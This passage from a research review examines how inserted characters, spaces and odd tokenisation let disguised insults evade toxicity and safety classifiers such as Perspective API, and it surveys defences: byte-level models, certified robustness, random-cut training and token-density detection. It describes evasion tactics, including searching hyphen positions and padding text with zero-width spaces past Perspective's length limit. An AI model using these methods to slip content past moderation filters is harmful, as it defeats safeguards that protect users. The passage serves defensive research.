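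The launch covered the ten new languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish. English stayed on an older model by default, and the new model was available only as a separate experimental score. The redesign therefore did not immediately change the standard score for an English insult such as "st.upid". German had not moved to the new model either, which may be why Wunderlin found so many identical scores for German in 2022. Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages over time.

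### Other ways to read characters

CharacterBERT, from 2020, builds one vector for each word from its characters, which keeps the sequence short. Tay and colleagues point out that models of this kind still need software to separate the words first. If that software splits at punctuation, as BERT's does, it breaks "st.upid" into three parts and the model never receives it as one word. *CANINE* (2021) describes a model that reads characters directly, shortens the sequence with convolutions and runs at about the speed of BERT. ByT5 reads bytes and does not shorten the sequence.

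Tay and colleagues compared the costs by building the last two approaches into the same byte-level T5. They ran every model on 16 chips.

| Model | Input | Length after shortening | Training steps per second | Operations per pass (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T5 | 512 subwords | 512 | 9.3 | 11 |
| Byte-level T5, similar to ByT5 | 1,024 bytes | 1,024 | 8.2 | 29 |
| The same with CANINE's shortening | 1,024 bytes | 256 | 15 | 9.9 |
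| Charformer | 1,024 bytes | 512 | 11 | 16 |
| Charformer, deeper but smaller | 1,024 bytes | 512 | 14 | 13 |

These figures make the byte models look more efficient than they are, because 512 subwords cover about 2,100 bytes, twice as much text as the byte models process. For the same amount of text, the byte-level T5 needs about 5.4 times as many operations as ordinary T5, and the deeper Charformer needs about 2.4 times as many.

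The shortening method made almost no difference to accuracy on toxicity. On Civil Comments, accuracy was 82.8% for the byte-level T5, 82.9% with CANINE's shortening and 83.0% for Charformer. The subword T5 was 81.2% accurate.

### Robustness results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments support the idea that models that read smaller units cope better with altered spelling. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenisers which keep whole words tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) gave CANINE, BERT and two of BERT's relatives the same additional training, then tested how well they judged whether sentences had similar meanings. When they replaced a random tenth of the characters, CANINE kept 70% of its original score and the subword models kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted a tenth of the words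 instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%. They trace the difference to tokenisation. In the subword tokenisers they measured, changing one character altered about three tokens, while deleting a word altered between one and two.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) and *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) both studied language models that learn to group bytes. Both used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Byte-level models did better than token-based ones when the researchers altered the text in five ways, including adding spaces between letters, deleting letters and repeating them.

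A third study found a much smaller advantage. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a subword model, into a byte-level model. They tested both models on the same five alterations of HellaSwag, then trained both on altered text and tested them again. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25.

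| Model | Ordinary text | Spaces between letters | Average of five alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 73.76 | 46.62 | 54.10 |
| Byte-level | 72.90 | 48.78 | 53.29 |
| Subword, trained on altered text | 71.90 | 46.59 | 57.23 |
| Byte-level, trained on altered text | 73.58 | 56.07 | 58.97 |

Before the extra training, reading bytes brought no overall benefit. Bao and colleagues found that the converted model had learned to end a group of bytes just before each space. This works well in normal writing, but when there is a space between all the letters, the model cuts the text into single characters. Penalising the model for ending groups before spaces made it less sensitive to alterations but lowered its accuracy on ordinary text to 58.50%.

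Training improved the byte model's performance on spaced letters by 7.3 points but didn't help the subword model. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the subword model's fixed vocabulary. One pair of models is weak evidence for such a general limit, and the subword model did improve on three of the other alterations.

Subword models remain common in moderation, and inserted spaces still mislead them. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reports a score of only 0.41 on hateful sentences with added spaces. The study's remedy was to clean the text first by replacing look-alike characters, removing spaces between letters and collapsing repeated letters. On another set of Polish prompts, six kinds of attack lowered the classifier's average F1 score by about 9 points, and cleaning recovered 6.9 of those points.

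### The attacker still chooses the characters

A byte model has no unknown words, but an attacker can still choose its input. "Stupid" has five gaps between its letters, and an English keyboard has 32 punctuation marks and symbols, so there are 160 ways to insert a single mark. Each gives a byte model a different input (high sensitivity, in Pruthi and colleagues' terms), so an attacker who can see the model's scores has 160 chances to mislead it. DeepWordBug had already shown that this kind of search can badly mislead a network that reads characters. Lees and colleagues altered letters at random, so their results don't show how well Perspective's model would withstand such a search.

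An undisguised insult could also get past Perspective if it came late enough in a text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers used the service, reports that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation omitted. The limit may have been in bytes rather than characters, since Jigsaw trained the new model on sequences of at most 512 bytes. If so, adding a zero-width space, which is invisible but takes three bytes, after every letter would mean the model read only about 125 letters.

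### Proving that a label can't change

Tests can show that particular attacks fail, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead prove, for individual texts, that no attack within a given edit distance can change the label. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.)

Their method starts with the margin, g, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other. It then calculates a limit, G, on how much a single edit can change the margin. The label is safe for at least k edits, where

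k = g / G, rounded down.

If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits can't reduce the margin below 0.7, so the label stays the same.

The limit is calculated from the network's embeddings and weights. Inserting a character adds one embedding to the sequence, deleting a character removes one, and substituting a character swaps one for another. One edit therefore changes the input by at most the size of the largest embedding or the largest difference between two embeddings, whichever is greater. Each later layer can multiply the change by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and G is the product of these factors. During training, the researchers divide each layer by its factor, which keeps G at or below 1.

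The guarantee covers every character that occurs in the dataset, including punctuation and spaces. It therefore applies to "ter-rible", which Jones and colleagues' guarantee excluded, and counts the hyphen as one edit.

The table shows results in percent for the version of each classifier that had the most texts proved safe against one edit. For the third column, the researchers ran the classifier on every possible one-edit version of each text.

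| Dataset | Accuracy, no edits | Correct on every one-edit version | Proved for one edit | Proved for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

On AG's News, about 23% of texts were safe against any single edit, although the method couldn't prove it. But the proof took only about a hundredth of a second per news item, while checking every version took 29 seconds, with up to 85,686 versions to try. The fake news results look much better, but they come from only 50 articles.

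The guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, the same kind of classifier with ordinary training was 86% to 89% accurate, but the method could not prove any text safe. With the restricted training, accuracy was 63% to 67%, not far above the 55.7% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

All of these classifiers read characters through a single convolutional layer. The proof doesn't extend to Transformers or to models with subword tokenisers, so it doesn't apply to Charformer or BERT. Two edits are also few for a real attack, since adding one dot to each of three insults already takes three.

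### Perspective's closure

Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and states that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service.

Even before the closure, nobody could repeat the 2017 test exactly. Jigsaw retrained the models without publishing version numbers, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They cite a 2023 study by other researchers that rescored a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. If "st.upid" scores higher now than in 2017, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is the byte-level design, new training comments or a change in how Jigsaw scaled the scores.

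After Perspective closes, researchers won't be able to score new text with it. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Their archive includes Civil Comments, the Wikipedia comments and the three-label tweets that several of the earlier experiments used. It also records when they requested each score, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

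The archive will be useful for comparing other classifiers with Perspective on unaltered text, but much less useful for studying disguised words. It includes HateCheck, so the scores for that test's missing and added spaces will remain available, but it doesn't include the nine phrases from 2017. Attacks such as DeepWordBug and Charmer can't be run on the archive because they need a new score for every change they try, and its list of scores is fixed.

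Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models, which would make such tests possible again. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on comments that Jigsaw published for public competitions. But it is a separate model, so testing the dotted insults on it would not show whether reading bytes fixed the problem in Perspective.

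## Teaching subword models to cope with broken words, 2024 to 2026

Jigsaw dealt with disguised words by building a model that reads bytes. A less drastic option is to keep the subword tokeniser and help the model recognise a word from its fragments. Recent research suggests that models can learn this, but most experiments didn't insert anything into the text.

The usual experiment changes only how a word is split into tokens. Instead of receiving "terrible" as one token, the model receives ter, r and ible, which still spell "terrible". An attacker's hyphen also changes the text, so the model receives ter, -, r and ible. Changing only the split shows how much harm the fragments do by themselves, but it leaves out the hyphen's own embedding, which can also push a classifier towards a particular label, as Formento, Ng and Foo found with BERT. People who post comments can't control the split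 directly, because the website's software tokenizes the text. The results therefore matter for disguised insults only if they carry over to text with real insertions.

### Ordinary text with unusual cuts

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three language models trained to follow instructions, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered questions from 20 benchmarks, on subjects such as science, common sense and arithmetic. Each question was split in the usual way, at random into smaller pieces, and into single characters. The models had no extra training for this. The table shows the average percentage of its original score that each model kept.

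| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models that scored higher on normally tokenized text also kept more of their scores when the tokenization changed, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On a set of easy science questions with four options each, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it received the text as single characters. It kept 43% of its score but only 19% of its lead over guessing. Qwen 2.5 fell only from 94.4% to 90.8% on the same questions. All three models also lost more on multiple-choice questions than on those with short written answers, and classifying a comment is more like answering a multiple-choice question.

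A few splits can also be far more harmful than the average suggests. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) tested 526 splits, each of a single token in one of 20 sentences, and measured how likely OLMo 2 then was to produce the expected continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits raised it, but the worst reduced it to about 1/56 of its original value. An attacker who tries different hyphen positions is looking for these rare cases, which is how the apostrophe search did so much damage to BERT.

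### Why models may treat odd cuts as misspellings

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a language model recognises an oddly cut word but treats it as misspelled. They checked this with two tests on Llama 3.1, before and after instruction training. In the first, the model had to repeat an oddly cut word and correct any typos. It succeeded 90.8% of the time before instruction training and 92.0% after. In the second, it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where one word had a real spelling mistake and the other was spelled correctly but oddly cut. It scored 48.2% before and 55.8% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

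If this explanation is right, a model uses much the same ability to understand words split in unusual ways and words with real typos, so results on one are some evidence about the other. Inserted punctuation could still be harder, because the model has to ignore a token that doesn't belong to the word.

The two versions of Llama differed much more in what they wrote. When given text as single characters, language models without instruction training produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin", apparently imitating the mistakes in the question. Instruction training largely fixed this. When Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller model without the markers that separate a question from its answer, the share of correctly spelled words in its output fell from 78.6% to 7.0%. This part of the explanation matters less for a classifier, because it only has to produce a label and the earlier version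 of Llama could already recognise the words.

Wolf and colleagues cite research by Guy Kaplan and others on how a model combines the pieces of a word. The first few layers bring information from the pieces together at the last piece's position. Later steps turn that information into something close to the embedding the whole word would have had.

### Random cuts in training

A developer can also train a model on the same text split into tokens in many different ways. Unlike adversarial training on punctuation, this requires no altered text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to choose the splits. It begins with StochasTok, an existing method that starts with the normal tokens, then repeatedly picks a random token from the current sequence and replaces it with two shorter ones from the vocabulary. The developer sets the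 number of splits as a proportion of the original tokens, so a setting of 0.5 gives a 100-token text 50 splits.

StochasTok can't produce every possible split of a word. Suppose the vocabulary contains "terrible", "terr", "ible", "ter", "rib", "le" and the single letters. StochasTok can split "terrible" into terr and ible, then split terr into ter and r. But it can't produce ter, rib, le, which a hyphen after "ter" could produce, because the first split would require "terrib" or "rible", and neither is in the vocabulary.

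StochasTok also makes some splits more likely than others. Suppose that after the first split, the left piece can be divided in one way and the right piece in four. StochasTok selects each piece with probability 1/2, so the left piece's only division has a probability of 1/2 and each of the right piece's divisions has a probability of 1/8. Choosing uniformly among the five divisions would give each a probability of 1/5.

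Steger and colleagues designed two alternatives. StochasTok-uni first sets how many times to split each token, then picks among all the ways to do so with equal probability. Uniform-k picks with equal probability among all the ways to split the entire text a given number of times, including those that produce pieces crossing the original token boundaries.

Researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on spelling questions, such as which of four words ends in "o". The table shows the model's accuracy in percent when the questions were split into subwords in the usual way, and the change in percentage points when they were split at random.

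| Cuts used in training | Splits per token | Accuracy, normal cuts | Change with random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-uni | 1 | 95.0 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-k | 1 | 94.8 | +2.8 |

With one split per token, every method removed nearly all of the loss without lowering accuracy on normal cuts. The choice of method mattered more when a program searched for the most damaging cut of each question. Accuracy then fell to 6.1% for the model trained on normal cuts and to 69.6% for one trained with Uniform-k.

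Spelling questions probably exaggerate the benefit, since they test exactly what fragments reveal. Steger and colleagues also gave a larger Llama model ten solved examples with random cuts instead of retraining it. On randomly cut questions, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.8% for spelling but only from 63.0% to 63.9% for common sense. But examples in a prompt teach a model much less effectively than retraining does, so this doesn't show how much a retrained model would gain on ordinary questions.

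### What random cuts cost

Using random cuts from the start of training hurt performance more. Steger and colleagues trained a small model of 50 million parameters from scratch with half a split per token. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on normally cut text. The model also lost 1.8 to 5 points on four general benchmarks.

Wolf and colleagues explain much of this cost mathematically. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and in this experiment the text it had to predict was also cut at random. Even a perfect model can't know which cut will come next. If a word has four equally likely cuts, this uncertainty adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the lowest loss the model can reach. In general,

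lowest loss = lowest loss on the text itself + average entropy of the cuts

where entropy measures how unpredictable the cuts are. Cutting only the input adds nothing, because the cuts contain no information about the right answer. A classifier's output is a label, so random cuts in its training texts should not raise the lowest loss it can reach. In practice a model may still fall short of that minimum, and Wolf and colleagues lost some benchmark accuracy even though they cut only the input.

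Two studies offer a little evidence on whether the benefits carry over to altered text. Steger and colleagues tested their small model on TokSuite's questions, this time with normal cuts. Training on random cuts raised accuracy on questions with keyboard slips from 29.3% to 41.5%, but lowered it from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions, which normally have an apostrophe inside a word. These percentages are consistent with sets of only 41 questions, so the changes would be five and seven answers. Wolf and colleagues found that models trained to respond consistently to different cuts also refused harmful requests more reliably after random character substitutions, which the training had not included. Neither study measured whether a toxicity or spam classifier would recognise a word with a hyphen in it.

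### What the theorem assumes

Steger and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a new cut can change a model's output:

change in output ≤ √2 × ‖W‖ × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

Here k is the number of changed tokens, ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding table, d is the length of each embedding, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the network's other weights. Quadrupling the number of changed tokens therefore at most doubles the limit.

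The theorem assumes a single-layer Transformer with embeddings of limited size and activation functions that never magnify a difference between two inputs. Real language models have many layers. The proof also treats a change in how text is split into tokens as replacing up to k tokens in place, but splitting a token in two adds one to the sequence and shifts every later token.

Even if the limit holds, it doesn't show that random cuts help, because it applies to any model of this kind regardless of training. Training on random cuts would lower the limit only if it made the weights smaller. Steger and colleagues provide better support with a separate measurement, which found that different cuts of the same word produced more similar internal representations after this training.

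### Combining the first and last layers

*Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024), a paper from South Korea, tested a defence directly on offensive-language classifiers. The researchers altered words in two collections of Korean comments in eight ways. Three were insertions: a space, a character such as "@", "!" or "1", or a run of the Korean letter that people type for laughter. The other five copied or separated the sounds within Korean syllables.

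Their examples show both kinds of damage that inserted symbols can do. The Korean word for "trash" was a single token in their main BERT model's vocabulary, but an "@" after the first syllable turned it into four known tokens. The laughing letters merged with that first syllable to form a syllable the vocabulary lacked, so the tokeniser replaced the whole word with the unknown token.

BERT's 12 layers each produce a vector for a special marker at the start of the text, and a classifier normally uses only the last one. Yu and colleagues reasoned that the early layers keep more information about the individual tokens, while the last is better at judging whether a text is offensive. They tried adding the first layer's vector to the last:

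combined vector = h₁ + h₁₂

Another version, max pooling, takes the largest value in each position across all 12 vectors. If there were only two layers, with vectors (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5), addition would give (0.6, −0.4) and max pooling would give (0.4, 0.1).

The classifiers were trained on unaltered comments and tested on comments in which a share of the words had been altered. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, averaged over the classes.

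| Model and layers used | Unaltered | 30% of words | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on clean text, last | 78.64 | 75.19 | 67.96 | 62.44 |
| The same, first and last | 79.21 | 77.02 | 71.21 | 65.49 |
| BERT trained on online comments, last | 79.64 | 77.17 | 71.33 | 66.96 |
| The same, max pooling | 80.23 | 77.57 | 73.64 | 71.06 |

Adding the first layer helped the model trained on clean text at every level, and made it nearly as good as the model whose original training text included noisily spelled online comments. Max pooling worked best for the model trained on comments but made the clean-text model slightly worse when 90% of the words were altered, so a developer would have to test which combination suits a particular model.

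These scores mix all eight alterations. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues used only insertions, in 60% of the words. The model trained on clean text scored 70.66 with its last layer and 72.54 with the first layer added. Insertions had lowered its score by about 8 points, so adding the first layer recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. This change adds no weights to the model and needs no altered training text. But the insertions included spaces and Korean letters, so there is no score for symbols alone. The program also placed the insertions at random instead of searching for the most harmful position.

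### Counting characters per token

Fragmentation can also help a defender, because broken words need more tokens than whole ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low. The tokeniser has to run anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

One example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. Replacing every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet kept the length the same but raised the count to 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokeniser was 2.92 characters per token, and those for three others were between 2.69 and 2.81. On about 120,000 prompts, the method separated ordinary English from five kinds of encoded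 text with more than 99% accuracy.

A single hyphen would go undetected in a text this long. If it split a one-token word into four tokens (ter, -, r, ible), the passage would have 614 characters and 131 tokens, and the average would fall only from 4.79 to 4.69 characters per token. An attacker would have to do this to 31 of the passage's 114 words to bring the average below 2.92.

Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking five tokens at a time to find a short disguised part in a longer text. Suppose a tokeniser splits "the film was ter-rible" into the, film, was, ter, -, r, ible, and counts each space as part of the next token. The whole sentence averages 22/7, or 3.14, characters per token and would pass. The last five tokens average 14/5, or 2.8, which is just below the thresholds for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 but above those for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

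Such a sensitive check would probably cause many false alarms. "No, I'm ok" has ten characters and could easily become five tokens (No, a comma, I, 'm and ok), for an average of 2.0, so it would look more suspicious than the broken "terrible". The method is better suited to words like "t-e-r-r-i-b-l-e", where nearly every character may become a separate token. Zychlinski and Kainan tested ciphers and other encodings, including replacing letters with digits, but not inserted punctuation. They also needed a second tokeniser to distinguish disguised English from languages such as Chinese and Arabic, which naturally have few characters per token.

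### Evidence on current language models

No known 2026 study tests current general-purpose language models as toxicity or spam classifiers on words with inserted punctuation, though one may exist, particularly for spam. The closest evidence is from older models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how often three language models, none of them trained for the task, mislabelled the sentences in HateCheck. On hateful sentences with added spaces, Llama 3 was wrong 7.8% of the time, Flan-T5 24.8% and Mistral 33.0%. All three made fewer errors on these sentences than the two BERT detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested, but Mistral made more than Perspective.

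Llama 3 labelled too many sentences as hateful, which makes its result less impressive. It was wrong on 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and on 71% of those in which people reclaim a slur for themselves. A model that labels too much as hateful will also catch more disguised insults. Mistral's errors are a better indication of the effect of the added spaces. It missed 22% of hateful descriptions in ordinary spelling, compared with 33% of hateful sentences with added spaces.

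Results on other tasks are mixed. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many language models still performed notably well when invisible characters outnumbered visible ones several times over. But *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that altered characters harmed reasoning in four families of open models and in frontier systems. Adding harmless text of the same length did not, so the fragments caused the harm. No repair at the time of use worked consistently. The harm also depended on which part of the text was altered, which is a problem for moderation because an attacker will normally alter the insult.

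Repair worked better for the small Polish safety classifier in *Baszta*. Inserted spaces lowered its average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.409, and cleaning the text first brought it back to 0.485. The spaces changed 10.0% of its labels without cleaning and 2.4% with it. The classifier had been trained on text with look-alike letters, missing accents and digits in place of letters, but not added spaces or repeated characters. Without cleaning, look-alikes and missing accents lowered its F1 score by no more than 0.02, while repeated characters lowered it by 0.20. Digits in place of letters still lowered it by 0.08, so the training did not protect equally against every alteration it covered. The researchers wrote the cleaning rules to reverse alterations they had generated themselves, and they caution that the results don't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts to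 the defence.
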